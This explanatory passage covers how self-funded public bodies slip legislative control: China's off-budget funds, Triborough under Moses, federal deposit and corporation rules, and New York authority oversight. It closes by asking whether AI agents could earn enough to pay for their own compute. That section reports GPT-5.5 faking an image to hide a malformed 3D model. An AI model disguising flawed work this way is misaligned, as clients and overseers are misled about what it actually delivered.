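China later extended its budget rules to cover money raised outside the budget. The Ministry of Finance's *Report on China's central, local budgets (2011)* said that the government had drawn up full budgets for its special-purpose funds and was bringing "unauthorized departmental coffers under control." The ministry's figures for central extra-budgetary spending, published in CEIC's *China Government Revenue and Expenditure*, end in 2010, at 38.6 billion yuan. The Budget Law, which the legislature revised in 2014, requires governments to include all their revenue and spending in the budget and to hand all revenue to the state treasury, according to China Daily's *Budget Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2018).

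Including income in a budget did not guarantee control over it. In 2010 local governments received 2.9 trillion yuan from selling rights to use state-owned land, more than four times China's recorded extra-budgetary revenue the year before. This income was in the budget for special-purpose funds, but it was more than twice the budgeted amount. The Ministry of Finance told the legislature that land revenue urgently needed better management.

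Local governments in China also found other ways to spend outside the budget. The central government strictly limited their borrowing, so cities set up companies to borrow for them. When regulators restricted these companies, some cities disguised loans as partnerships with private firms or as purchasing contracts. Mano and Stokoe (2017) found in *Reassessing the Perimeter of Government Accounts in China* that new investment funds had also begun to pay for public infrastructure off the government's books.

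Wong attributes the borrowing to a mismatch, which the reforms left in place, between local governments' responsibilities and their revenue. The central government restricted their debt but still expected them to build schools, hospitals and roads. This is evidence that fiscal limits can push spending off the budget, but one cannot tell from China's experience how much the limits contributed by themselves, because cities were also short of revenue, and cheap credit and rising land prices made borrowing attractive.

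Closing off the extra income also caused problems. After 2015, tax cuts and slower growth reduced local revenue, and stricter budget rules left local governments with fewer other sources of income. Many counties struggled to pay their staff, and social spending began to fall as a share of GDP. A sponsor that takes away a body's independent income may have to replace that income if it wants the work to continue.

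### Discovery and the remaining controls

Secrecy protected the Enterprise, and its funding collapsed soon after the public learned of it. Chinese leaders knew about the extra-budgetary funds, since the statistics bureau published the totals. The government still took decades to end them because it relied on the services they paid for. A sponsor may therefore let a body keep its independent income for years, even when the sponsor can see that income.

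Both countries eventually relied on controls other than refusing money. Congress's vote in 1984 had not stopped the operation. The Enterprise had its own income, but it kept the money in ordinary banks. Shortly after the affair became public, Switzerland froze its accounts at the request of the United States, cutting it off from the $7.8 million still held in 16 of them.

China's central government also controlled local officials' promotions. It made leading officials responsible for their governments' debts and entered those debts in the officials' personnel records, while financial regulators tightened the rules for lenders. Wong reports that the growth of hidden local debt appears to have slowed since 2018. Estimates of the debt already built up ranged from 46 to 75 percent of GDP.

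## Replacing the leadership and taking the surplus

New York State regained control of Triborough by removing Robert Moses, putting the authority under a board that the governor appointed, and having that board hand over the toll revenue left after the authority's costs. The state did not cancel the tolls or break any promises to bondholders.

### The resignations of 1962

In November 1962, Governor Nelson Rockefeller asked Moses to give up the chairmanship of the State Council of Parks. Voters had just approved $100 million in park bonds, and Rockefeller wanted the credit, according to *How The Sound Was “Saved”* (2004), a student paper based on newspaper reports. Moses replied by offering to resign from all five of his state posts. Similar threats had worked before because his parks were popular and no governor wanted to be the one who fired him, but Rockefeller accepted the resignations.

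Moses still held three city posts, including the chairmanship of Triborough. In February 1965 he announced a $100 million bridge across Long Island Sound, from Oyster Bay to Westchester County. Triborough had a surplus and could borrow cheaply, but the law let it operate only in New York City, so Moses needed the legislature to extend its territory. Rockefeller called the plan "completely premature." George McLaughlin, a Triborough board member, complained that Moses had not asked the other members. The bill failed. Toll income had not helped Moses in 1939 either, when he needed federal permission for a bridge to the Battery.

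### Two plans for a merger

John Lindsay became mayor in 1966 and proposed merging Triborough with the Transit Authority, which ran the city's subways and buses at a large loss. The mayor would have appointed most of the new agency's board and could have spent toll revenue on transit. Moses's allies in the state capital accused Lindsay of trying to destroy confidence in Triborough's bonds. Rockefeller, who had earlier supported the idea, stayed out of the fight, and the proposal failed.

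Rockefeller then proposed a larger plan of his own to place Triborough, the Transit Authority and the commuter railroads under a state agency, soon renamed the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), with his aide William Ronan as chairman. *Rockfeller proposes what would become MTA*, a set of notes on a June 1966 New York Times report, records that Rockefeller designed the plan to avoid legal questions about the rights of Triborough's bondholders.

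The plan also needed voters to approve $2.5 billion of state bonds. To win over voters upstate, Rockefeller said Triborough's surpluses would free the state from worrying about transit deficits. Moses calculated that the surpluses were too small for this and that interest on the bonds would cost taxpayers $1 billion. He was about to give his figures to the press when he met Rockefeller on March 9, 1967, and he left the meeting supporting the plan.

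The public explanation was that Rockefeller had promised safeguards for Triborough's bonds. *How The Sound Was “Saved”* says he more likely promised Moses a seat on the MTA's board or the bridge across the Sound. Rockefeller endorsed the bridge less than two weeks later. Moses also wrote in a book that Rockefeller and Ronan had told him "several times" that building it would be his primary responsibility. *New York’s Master Builders*, a hostile 1973 article in The Village Voice, quotes the passage.

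Rockefeller signed the merger into law in May 1967, and voters approved the bonds. When the MTA took over on March 1, 1968, Moses learned that he had no seat on its board. He became a consultant at $35,000 a year, with no power to make decisions. Ballon and Jackson treat this as the end of his 34 years as the city's master builder. Triborough's income had protected him from a mayor who controlled only part of his budget. But he wanted a bridge that only the state could authorize, which gave the governor leverage over him.

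### What the bondholders kept

Chase Manhattan Bank, the trustee for Triborough's bondholders, challenged the merger in court. The surplus from good years protected bondholders in bad years, so spending it on subways would make their bonds riskier even if every payment still arrived on time.

The bondholders accepted the merger in February 1968, weeks before it took effect, so no court decided whether it broke their contracts. Their trustee was Chase, whose president, David Rockefeller, was the governor's brother. A trustee without that family tie might have fought the merger longer.

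The state could gain so much without challenging the bonds partly because of how the law divides Triborough's powers and income. Triborough remained a separate corporation with the same bridges, debts and contracts. Section 552 of the Public Authorities Law, which the MTA (2026) reprints in its annual report, makes every member of the MTA's board a member of Triborough's. Triborough still controls its crossings and collects tolls "for the benefit of the holders" of its bonds.

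New York State's *Protection of bondholders* (2012) also preserves Triborough's right to charge whatever tolls it needs to keep its contracts with bondholders. The tolls therefore pay running costs and debts first, and the state takes what remains. A bondholder could object that the state had removed a reserve, but not that it had taken money needed for the next payment.

Appointing a new board would not have let New York and New Jersey send the Port Authority's reserves to the railroads, because a 1962 covenant, which the Supreme Court upheld in *United States Trust*, restricted how the authority could spend them. A state can safely redirect a surplus only if it has not already promised lenders how the surplus will be used.

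### Dividing the surplus

*N.Y. Public Authorities Law Section 1219-A* sets the rules for sharing the money. In the first year, the mayor could make Triborough hand over everything it had saved by the end of 1967. In each of the next four years, the mayor could claim the previous year's surplus. In the model of income and savings, the state took the savings *S* and then prevented new savings from building up.

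The mayor could get this money only if the city had first budgeted $100 million for transit construction and equipment that year, or less if the Transit Authority asked for less. Transfers also stopped if the mayor left a Transit Authority request to spend such money unanswered for 90 days. These conditions made it harder for the city to replace its own transit spending with tolls.

Starting with the 1972 surplus, Triborough has transferred the money at the MTA's direction, without a request from the mayor. The Transit Authority gets the first $24 million and half of the rest, and the commuter railroads get the other half. The MTA can also put the money into funds that support its borrowing. The MTA's *2024 TBTA Operating Surplus* (2025) shows the calculation for 2024.

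| Triborough in 2024 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Tolls and other operating revenue | 2,610.5 |
| Running costs | −512.9 |
| Debt payments | −677.2 |
| Interest earned on bond money | +16.8 |
| Equipment bought from income | −8.6 |
| Other adjustments | −5.1 |
| Surplus for transit | 1,423.4 |

The surplus understates what transit received, because Triborough also borrows for transit projects. In 2024, about $237.5 million of its debt payments were for these loans, $163.4 million for the Transit Authority and $74.1 million for the rest of the MTA. The law requires adding these payments back to the surplus, dividing the total by the usual formula and then charging each system for its own loans.

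If all of those loans fall under this rule, the total to divide in 2024 was $1,660.9 million. The Transit Authority's share was $842.5 million, or $679.1 million after its loan payments. The railroads' share was $818.5 million, or $744.3 million after theirs. The railroads received more cash, even though the formula favors the Transit Authority, because Triborough had borrowed less for them.

The surplus fell to $1,343.6 million in 2025, according to the Triborough Bridge and Tunnel Authority's unaudited *Financial Statements as of and for the Years Ended December 31, 2025*. The MTA's preliminary figure for Triborough's total support for transit that year was $1,658.1 million. This wider measure subtracts the payments on Triborough's own debt but not those on its transit loans.

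The legislature has also given Triborough a new source of income, a toll on drivers who enter Manhattan's busiest districts. The authority began charging it in January 2025 and recorded $714 million from it in the first year. Lawmakers had less reason to fear this income because the law dedicates it to the tolling program and the MTA's construction plans.

### The state comes to depend on the tolls

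In 2024, Triborough needed about 36 cents of each dollar of operating revenue for its running costs and the debt on its own crossings. Nearly all the rest supported transit. The credit rating agency KBRA considers it a strength that Triborough sets tolls high enough to produce a surplus for transit.

Under the original acts, extra tolls would have brought the bridges to the city sooner. Now they reduce the money that politicians must find for trains and buses. A governor who wanted to cut tolls to the level the crossings need would have to replace about $1.7 billion a year. Legislators instead argue over how to share the surplus. BillTrack50's *NY S05578* (2025) describes a bill, in committee in January 2026, that would change the even split to 75 to 25.

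The state has also kept the Triborough Bridge and Tunnel Authority borrowing. In 2024 the authority repaid $1.08 billion of debt and issued $1.34 billion, which left it owing $9.3 billion, according to the Federal Highway Administration. At the end of 2025, its liabilities exceeded its assets by $5.2 billion, which the authority attributes to money it borrowed and passed on for transit.

Section 552 now keeps Triborough in existence until its own bonds, and any MTA bonds that depend on its income, have been repaid. After removing Moses, the state continued his practice of borrowing again because it would have lost a source of money by ending it.

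New York's formula at least limits the yearly transfer to what Triborough has left after paying its costs. Pennsylvania chose a riskier method in 2007, when it required its turnpike commission to make fixed yearly payments toward other transportation in the state. The commission borrowed to make the payments and then raised tolls year after year, partly to repay the loans. A fixed payment can exceed what a body earns, so it can leave even a profitable road heavily in debt.

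### Political control and accountability

The merger gave the governor most of Moses's power but did not guarantee the legislature or the public more say. The governor formally appoints the MTA's chairman and other voting members with the state Senate's consent, though the mayor and the suburban counties choose some of them.

In 1971 the legislature passed a bill to prohibit the bridge across the Sound, by 49 to 4 in the Senate and 131 to 8 in the Assembly. Rockefeller vetoed it. After he lobbied members, the bill's supporters could find only 93 of the 100 Assembly votes they needed to override him. Both houses passed a similar bill unanimously in 1972, and he vetoed that too. The Village Voice reports that the lieutenant governor then declared an override motion set aside without taking a vote.

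Outside bodies did more to stop the project. In February 1973 a federal judge barred the MTA from holding its planned hearings until it followed the rules on public notice. He found that its "dubious tactics" had largely prevented the public from taking part. The Department of the Interior then refused to let access roads cross a wildlife refuge that local residents had helped to assemble. Rockefeller eventually gave up the bridge, which the MTA had pursued on his behalf for five years while the legislature was unable to overrule him.

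Thirty years later, the MTA misled the public about its finances before raising fares and tolls. It announced a deficit of $2.8 billion for 2003 and 2004, although Triborough had no deficit, and held hearings on how to close the gap. The state comptroller, Alan Hevesi, had to issue subpoenas to complete his audit. He reported that the MTA had one financial plan for the public and another for itself, and that it had moved $512.5 million from 2002 into the next two years.

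The Automobile Club of New York sued over the tolls. Lippmann (2003), the trial judge in *Automobile Club of N.Y., Inc. v Fossella*, found the hearings "fundamentally flawed" because the public had been told of a budget gap that did not exist. Triborough had also failed to send the governor, the comptroller and legislative leaders a detailed financial report at least 120 days before the increase, as the law required.

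Triborough's lawyers replied that the courts had voided this reporting duty. They relied partly on *Patterson v. Carey*, the 1977 ruling that had protected the Jones Beach authority's bondholders from outside control of tolls. Lippmann rejected the argument. He read the decision of New York's highest court as striking down only the parts of the disclosure law that intruded on the comptroller's discretion, and leaving in place the duty to report, which gives the comptroller the information he needs to decide whether to review an authority's activities. The increases later survived on appeal. The MTA had also not filed a required five-year plan since 1999, and Lippmann noted that the governor, who had the clearest right to complain, had not done so. An official who benefits from an authority's income may have little interest in enforcing the rules that make its finances public.

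Political control can also make an authority easier to abuse. The governors of New York and New Jersey each appoint half of the Port Authority's board and influence who gets its senior jobs. In September 2013, allies of New Jersey Governor Chris Christie cut the lanes reserved for Fort Lee drivers at the George Washington Bridge from three to one, causing four days of traffic jams. They did it to punish Fort Lee's mayor for refusing to endorse Christie's reelection, and called it a traffic study.

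Christie denied knowing about the plan, and prosecutors did not charge him. A jury convicted one of his aides and one of his appointees at the Port Authority. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the convictions in 2020. It accepted that the officials had abused their power but ruled that the federal fraud laws apply only to schemes to obtain money or property. The Port Authority's toll income played no part in the scheme. Its managers answered to the governor's staff, who used their influence over the agency for a political purpose.

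Elected officials can also control an authority and still deny responsibility for it. In July 2015, Governor Andrew Cuomo said the MTA was not a state agency, while Mayor Bill de Blasio's staff suggested that it was and that the city should not have to pay for something it did not control. The MTA's chairman, Thomas Prendergast, had pointed out that the mayor chose four of the 17 voting board members and the governor six. In *1968-2015*, a blog post about the dispute, Kabak (2015) argues that New York had set up its transit authorities partly so that riders would blame appointees, rather than the politicians who appointed them, for higher fares.

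## Rules on cash, borrowing, audits and lifespan

New York regained control of Triborough through a law written for that authority. Legislatures have also made general rules for many public bodies, specifying where they must keep their money, who must approve their borrowing, what they must publish and when they must close. Nearly all of these rules exempted some bodies from the start.

### Depositing receipts in the Treasury

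Before 1849, federal officials commonly paid their expenses from the money they collected and sent the Treasury what was left. In 1845 customs collectors took in $30.9 million and deposited $26.3 million. The difference was more than a tenth of the federal government's usual yearly revenue, according to Stiff. Supporters of the Miscellaneous Receipts Act argued that it would reveal the government's full costs and prevent fraud.

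The 1849 act required officials to deposit the full amount, without deductions. It set no penalties, and some officials kept holding public money. In 1868 Congress made it embezzlement to hold back the proceeds of property captured in the South during the Civil War. That criminal penalty has since lapsed. Officials now generally have three days to deposit what they receive, and those who miss the deadline can lose their jobs and may have to forfeit money.

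An agency could still avoid the deposit rule by having someone else pay its bills. A related rule therefore bars agencies from supplementing their appropriations from outside sources unless a statute allows it. In 2017 GAO found that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets, had violated the 1849 act by arranging for its landlords to pay some of its costs. This would be a violation even if no commission employee handled the money.

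GAO reached a similar conclusion in 2006 about the Department of Energy, which had transferred uranium to a company to sell. The proceeds paid for decontamination work that the department would otherwise have had to fund. Penalties are harder to control because agencies can bargain over them. GAO lets an agency reduce a penalty if the offender pays for a project closely related to the offense, such as cleaning up its own pollution, but not if it donates to an unrelated school.

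Congress has made many exceptions to the deposit rule. It exempted the Post Office in the 1849 act itself. *Fees, Fines and Penalties* (Kosar 2021) explains that Congress was not regularly in session then, so the Post Office could not easily have sent all its postage revenue to the Treasury and waited for an appropriation to get it back. Congress has since let at least three dozen agencies keep gifts and has created corporations that fund themselves from sales.

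By Kosar's count, the government collected $349 billion in fees, fines and penalties in 2019. About $204 billion of this, or roughly 6 percent of federal revenue, was a type of income that agencies can generally spend without a new vote. More than half of the $349 billion came from the Postal Service and two federal electricity suppliers, the Tennessee Valley Authority and the Bonneville Power Administration.

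These totals overstate how much money Congress has given up control of. A 1902 law put the proceeds of western land sales into a fund that the Secretary of the Interior could spend on irrigation projects of his choice. Twelve years later, Congress kept the fund's source of income but required an appropriation before the money could be spent. In fiscal 2018, the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the projects, still got 77 percent of its money from special funds like this one, but Congress decided how much the bureau could spend, named projects and limited how many vehicles it could buy.

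### The Agency Accountability Act

A 2016 bill would have ended most of the exceptions. According to LegiScan's *Agency Accountability Act of 2016* (2016), agencies would have had to deposit every fee, fine, penalty and settlement in the Treasury's general fund, and could have spent the money only after Congress appropriated it. The bill died in committee. Senators introduced a new version in February 2017, and ProPublica's *Agency Accountability Act of 2017* (2017) lists no major action after its introduction.

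At a House hearing on the subject in December 2016, nobody could say for certain how much money was involved. A GAO witness said the total collected in fees was unknown, and did not recognize a White House figure of $534 billion that a member cited. *Written testimony concerning the agencies' expenditures of fees and H.R. 5499* (Kosar, 2016) gave $516 billion. Kosar's later tables give a 2016 total of $330 billion, but leave out about $150 billion of other collections.

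The main practical objection was delay. Victims compensated by the federal crime victims fund might have had to wait for Congress to appropriate the money or for a government shutdown to end. Yearly appropriations had already caused problems at the patent office. Congress set the office's budget months before the year began, so when applications rose unexpectedly, the office could not use all the extra fees to hire examiners.

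Some people also doubted that Congress had lost control. GAO regards a permanent right to spend fees as a form of appropriation, which Congress can limit in its yearly spending laws. Kosar wanted more yearly direction from Congress, but thought self-funded agencies that had responded well to oversight probably deserved more freedom. He advised Congress to first find out which agencies collected money and what the law let them do with it.

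A yearly vote seems to suit an agency that builds dams over many years better than one whose workload depends on how many people apply. Congress exempted the Post Office in 1849 for much the same reason.

### The Government Corporation Control Act

The federal government set up corporations during the Depression and the Second World War, and by the mid-1940s it owned 63 of them outright and 38 in part, according to GAO's *Congress Should Consider Revising Basic Corporate Control Laws* (1983). A 1934 executive order had required them to account to GAO for all their receipts and spending, but many soon won exemptions. A two-year Senate study concluded that the government had no effective overall control over them.

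In the Government Corporation Control Act, U.S. Congress (1945) set out to bring government corporations under "annual scrutiny." Each wholly owned corporation had to send a yearly budget to the President, who could revise it before passing it on to Congress. GAO would audit the corporations' accounts, with access to all their records, and tell Congress about any transaction it thought unlawful. The corporations had to pay for these audits.

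The Act also gave the Treasury control over their banking and borrowing, however much they earned. A corporation had to keep its accounts with the Treasury or, with the Treasury's approval, at a Federal Reserve bank or another designated bank. It could temporarily hold up to $50,000 elsewhere. Before a corporation sold bonds to the public, the Treasury had to approve their interest rate, repayment date and price, and the timing of the sale.

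The budget rule was weaker than a yearly appropriation. Congress would consider each corporation's budget and pass a law "if necessary," but the Act let corporations keep financing whatever existing law allowed, so a corporation with its own income could keep operating if Congress did nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government Corporations* finds that Congress can restrict these budgets but seldom does, because members pay little attention to corporations with complex projections and little direct effect on the federal budget. In 1975, at GAO's request, Congress also reduced the required frequency of audits from every year to at least once every three years.

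Corporations that the government only partly owned had more freedom. They did not have to submit budgets, and GAO could audit them under the Act only for periods when they held government capital. Once a corporation had repaid all that capital, it no longer needed the Treasury's approval for its bonds or bank accounts. A corporation that earned enough to buy out the government therefore became independent of both the government and the rules. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which the Act classed as partly owned, later retired all its government stock.

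The Act also applied only to the corporations it named. Congress created 30 more from the mid-1960s on and left 17 of them outside the controls, so by 1983 the law did not cover 23 of the 47 corporations. President Dwight Eisenhower had asked Congress in 1958 and 1959 to extend the budget and audit rules to all government corporations, but the farm credit banks argued successfully to be excluded. GAO recommended defining a government corporation instead of relying on a list. In 2011 the law still used a list, which included at least one corporation that no longer existed.

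### Putting everything in one budget

The next reform, a unified budget covering all federal programs, made spending easier to see. A presidential commission recommended it in 1967, and the government has used it since its budget for 1969. But the commission wanted to leave out privately owned, government-sponsored corporations, and Congress soon excluded some federal bodies too. The Office of Management and Budget's *Off-Budget Federal Entities* reports that at least one federal body has been off-budget every year since 1971.

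The largest gap in the 1980s was the Federal Financing Bank, a Treasury body that bought other agencies' debt with money it borrowed from the Treasury. The budget totals left out its spending, so any agency could move some of its own spending or lending off the books by dealing with the bank, as the conservative Heritage Foundation complained in *Putting Off-Budget Federal Spending Back on the Books*.

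Congress closed this gap in December 1985 with a deficit-reduction law. According to the negotiators' report, quoted in Budget Counsel's *BBEDCA (Contents)*, the law put all federal entities that were then off-budget back on the budget. The section on the Federal Financing Bank, reprinted in Justia's *2014 US Code* (2014), treats the bank's transactions as a way of financing the agency whose debt it buys, so an agency could no longer keep its spending out of the budget totals by borrowing from the bank.

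Yet Congress took Social Security off the budget the same year and the Postal Service in 1989. Both were still off-budget in the figures the Office of Management and Budget published in 2026. The office adds them back when it reports combined totals, so they are hardly hidden. A unified budget also does not require a yearly vote on everything in it. China's land revenue far exceeded its budgeted amount even after the government put it in a budget.

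### Approval for new debt in New York

New York introduced its main control on authority borrowing after a default. The state had created the Urban Development Corporation in 1968 to build housing quickly, and the corporation sold "moral obligation" bonds. If its reserves fell short, officials would ask the legislature to refill them, but the legislature had no legal duty to agree. This let the corporation borrow on the state's reputation without the voter approval that the state constitution requires for most state debt. In February 1975 it defaulted on more than $100 million of short-term notes, and the state had to rescue it.

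The legislature responded in 1976 by creating the Public Authorities Control Board. The authorities it covers need its approval before they can finance a project, and it may approve only if it finds that they have enough money committed to complete the work. The governor appoints the board's members, most of them on the recommendation of legislative leaders. Approval requires the votes of all three voting members, one chosen by the governor, one by the Senate majority leader and one by the Assembly speaker.

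This gives each house nearly the same power it has over a yearly appropriation, since a project stops if either one withholds its consent. The rule was intended to prevent defaults, but it also became a way to bargain over policy. In 2005 the leaders of both houses used the board to block a football stadium on the West Side of Manhattan, for which the state would have paid $300 million. Assembly Speaker Sheldon Silver objected that the development around it would compete with the rebuilding of Lower Manhattan, in his own district.

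The Control Board covers only the authorities named in its statute, and Triborough and the MTA are not among them. It also considers one project at a time and does not limit total borrowing, whereas the CFPB's funding is capped. By 2022 New York's state and local authorities owed $329 billion, more than that year's state budget of $220 billion. These are the comptroller's figures, as summarized in *Public Authorities by the Numbers 2022* (2023) by Reinvent Albany, a group that campaigns for open government.

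New York State has its own reason to keep authorities borrowing, since legislators who restricted it would have to pay for projects another way or cancel them. The state's proposed capital plan for fiscal 2027 to 2031 relies on authority bonds for $53.3 billion of its $106.1 billion, according to CNHI's *DiNapoli release report on proposed executive budget*. The Office of the New York State Comptroller's *Public Authorities by the Numbers* (2022) had already called for an end to "backdoor borrowing" that gets around limits on state debt.

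### Making authorities publish their accounts

New York turned to disclosure in 2005, two years after its comptroller's critical audit of the MTA. Governor George Pataki set up a commission on authority reform, and the legislature passed the Public Authorities Accountability Act, which created the Authorities Budget Office to collect and review authorities' finances. A second law, the Public Authorities Reform Act of 2009, gave the office more independence and enforcement power. *20 Years Later* (Norkin, 2026) describes the 2009 law as the culmination of this reform movement.

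Authorities must file a budget, an annual report and an independent audit every year. In 2023, 147 of the 594 authorities the office oversaw, about a quarter, had missed at least one of these filings, and 93 had missed all three, according to Reinvent Albany's *Ninety-Three State/Local Public Authorities Did Not File Any Financial Disclosures* (2023). The office's September 2025 report listed 156 authorities that had broken the yearly disclosure rules, again about a quarter of the total, which was just over 600.

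The office's strongest penalty applies when an authority has not filed annual reports for three years in a row. The office can then censure the authority and start a process that could remove its board members. Norkin (2026), in *Testimony of Joshua Norkin, Director of the Authorities Budget Office*, told legislators that the office was putting such authorities on notice that month and would give more time to those that needed help.

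Authorities that do publish records may still reveal little. The office reviewed the minutes of 397 meetings at 16 authorities and found that boards had gone into closed session at 326 of the meetings. Of the 549 reasons the boards gave for doing so, the office judged 240 proper and 145 not allowed by law, including "marketing strategies." Most of the others were probably lawful but too vague. In a separate review of websites, the office found that 83 percent of the industrial development agencies it examined had not posted important documents about the sales tax exemptions they gave businesses.

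The office also had only 17 full-time employees in March 2026, compared with the 30 originally planned, according to Reinvent Albany's *Groups Urge $5.1 Million in Budget Funding for Authorities Budget Office* (2026). The authorities it oversees owed $333.1 billion. Six civic groups asked the governor and the Senate to raise the office's budget from $3.83 million to $5.13 million, and Reinvent Albany (2026) reports that it got $4.08 million. The office depends on a yearly vote for its funding, unlike most of the authorities it oversees.

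The number of authorities has more than doubled in 20 years. Norkin attributes this to local development corporations, nonprofits that towns and counties create to issue tax-exempt debt and distribute grants and loans. He says borrowing has moved to them from industrial development agencies, whose debt fell from $6.3 billion in 2020 to $4.4 billion in 2024. His figures only partly support this, because the debt that local development corporations issue on behalf of others rose by $1 billion over the same period, about half of the agencies' decline, and the corporations' total debt barely changed.

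The growth in the number of authorities is clearer, and it makes disclosure harder to enforce. The 1945 federal act addressed this problem by barring officials from creating a corporation to act for the government unless Congress authorized it. Norkin asked New York's legislators to consider ways to limit the growth of authorities, but the disclosure laws only add each new authority to the office's workload.

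### Expiry dates

Some temporary bodies do close. The federal government quickly liquidated most of the corporations it created for production in the First World War, and it abolished or absorbed many of those from the Depression and the Second World War. But it set up others, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority, with no end date.

An end date works best when the body cannot change it. Before 1945, federal officials had formed some government corporations under state law. Under the 1945 Act, the wholly owned ones could use federal money after June 30, 1948 only to wind up their affairs, unless Congress had given them a new charter, which they could lobby for but not grant themselves.

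An expiry date can stop a public body from making new loans even when it has its own income. The Export-Import Bank, which finances purchases of American exports, charges fees and interest, but its authority to lend expires unless Congress renews it. Congress let that authority lapse in July 2015, and the bank could manage its existing loans but not make new ones until Congress renewed it that December.

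The limit on Triborough's lifespan failed because the authority did not have to close until it had repaid its debts, and it could keep borrowing. A body under such a rule can sell a forty-year bond in year 0 and another in year 30, which moves the earliest date it must close from year 40 to year 70. Limiting the length of each loan doesn't prevent this, because the body can still take out new loans. The Golden Gate Bridge district did not need new bonds to survive, because the legislature gave it new work before it had repaid the old ones.

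A legislature could close the first gap by setting one final date for all of a body's bonds, including any that replace earlier ones. The body could then borrow less as the date approached. At 4 percent interest, a dollar of yearly tolls can repay about $20 of debt over forty years, $14 over twenty years and $8 over ten. The legislature would have to set the date before investors bought the bonds. The body might also struggle to pay for major repairs near the end.

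Even a firm end date binds only the authority, because the legislature can always extend it. Lawmakers may well want to if they have come to rely on the surplus, as New York's lawmakers did with Triborough's tolls.

| Rule | Point of control | Known gap |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit rule (1849) | Receipts go to the Treasury, and agencies need an appropriation to spend them | Congress has exempted many agencies |
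| Ban on topping up appropriations | Outsiders may not pay an agency's costs | Gift laws, and settlements that fund related projects |
| 1945 Act: budgets and audits | Congress reviews yearly plans, and GAO inspects the books | Spending continues if Congress does nothing; the Act covers only listed corporations |
| 1945 Act: banking and borrowing | The Treasury approves bank accounts and bond terms | Approval ends for partly owned corporations that repay the government's capital |
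| Unified budget | Budget totals show all federal spending | Congress can exclude a body by law, and inclusion does not require a yearly vote |
| Public Authorities Control Board | The governor's side and both houses must agree to a project's financing | It does not cover every authority or limit total debt |
| New York disclosure laws (2005 and 2009) | Authorities file budgets, reports and audits | About a quarter do not comply, and penalties are slow |
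| Expiry date | The body must close unless the legislature renews it | The legislature may extend it; if closure depends on repaying debt, the body can keep borrowing |

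## Whether AI agents can earn enough to pay for their own compute

Triborough's income was unusually safe. Drivers needed its bridges, and New York State had promised Triborough's lenders that it would block most competing crossings. An AI agent has no such protection. Its customers could easily hire a person or another agent instead, and it has to pay for compute while it looks for them.

### The break-even condition

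Qu and colleagues count an agent as self-funding when the revenue it can expect over a period, such as a day or a week, at least covers its operating costs:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + hosting + transaction fees + failed attempts.

Inference means running the AI model, which developers charge for by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. Tools are outside services the agent pays for, such as a second model. Hosting is the server and storage the agent runs on. Transaction fees are the cost of moving money, and failed attempts waste inference and tools on work that goes wrong. The total of these costs corresponds to *m* in the earlier model of income and savings.

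The condition concerns averages, so an agent can meet it and still run out of money in a bad month. Qu and colleagues expect a self-funding agent to keep a reserve for this reason.

According to the programmer Simon Willison, Google scheduled the price of its Gemini 4 Carbon model to double on December 1, 2026, to $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. Rereading text the model has recently read costs 20 cents per million tokens. For the cheaper Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the three prices are $1.50, $7.50 and 7.5 cents.

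Suppose an agent calls the model 200 times a day. On each call, the model reads 50,000 tokens, including 45,000 repeated from earlier calls, and writes 1,000. The costs after the third row are invented, and the last row is based on the assumption that failures add a quarter to spending on inference and tools.

| Cost per day | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated text, 9 million tokens | $1.80 | $0.68 |
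| New text, 1 million tokens | $4.00 | $1.50 |
| Text written, 200,000 tokens | $4.00 | $1.50 |
| Tools | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Hosting | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Transaction fees | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Failed attempts | $2.95 | $1.42 |
| Total | about $16 | about $8 |

At November's prices, the same agent would have paid about $10 a day for Carbon. Even at $16 a day, one $200 job every twelve days would cover its costs. Many human freelancers could manage that easily, so breaking even depends mostly on whether agents can find and finish paid work.

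### Success on freelance projects

The best controlled evidence on whether agents can finish such work is the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark that Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built from projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and count a success if a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. By July 2026 the best agent, Anthropic's Fable 5, succeeded on 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

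Qu and colleagues say that no comprehensive benchmark measures both what agents earn and what they spend. The Remote Labor Index comes fairly close, because each project has a known price and the testers capped what a model could spend on it. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* values the 240 projects at $143,991 in total, or about $600 each, although it gives the average as $632.60. The median is $200. An agent's expected income from attempting a project is the project's price multiplied by the agent's chance of success.

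| Model | Success rate | Expected income at $600 | Expected income at $200 | Spending cap per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $32 | $150 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $17 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $13 | $50 |

At the average price, Opus 4.8 would just break even if it spent its whole budget every time. Fable 5 succeeded almost twice as often but would lose $55 per attempt, because the testers gave it three times the budget. It would need to succeed a quarter of the time to cover its $150 budget. The models probably spent less than their full budgets on most projects, so the true results may be better.

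Other assumptions in the table favor the agents, namely that success is equally likely on cheap and expensive projects and that clients would pay an AI what they paid a professional. The testers also supplied a computer with more than 30 professional applications and, where necessary, a powerful chip for rendering, which an independent agent would have to pay for. Above all, the agents did not have to find clients or deal with them, since the benchmark leaves out work that requires direct contact. Brand and Burnham (2026) similarly argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this and two other benchmarks are so well defined and self-contained that high scores would not mean AI could do a whole job.

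An agent also needs an accurate way to check whether its work is good enough to send. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators. The judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3 percent. Even if the judge accepted every good project, an agent that relied on it would send clients nearly two bad projects for each good one. In one case, GPT-5.5 covered up a malformed 3D model by using an image generator to fake the picture of it.

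Models have improved since July. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye tested AI on the regular work of their research group, Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each scored an average of 65 percent against a list of requirements, but a client may pay nothing for work that meets only two-thirds of them.

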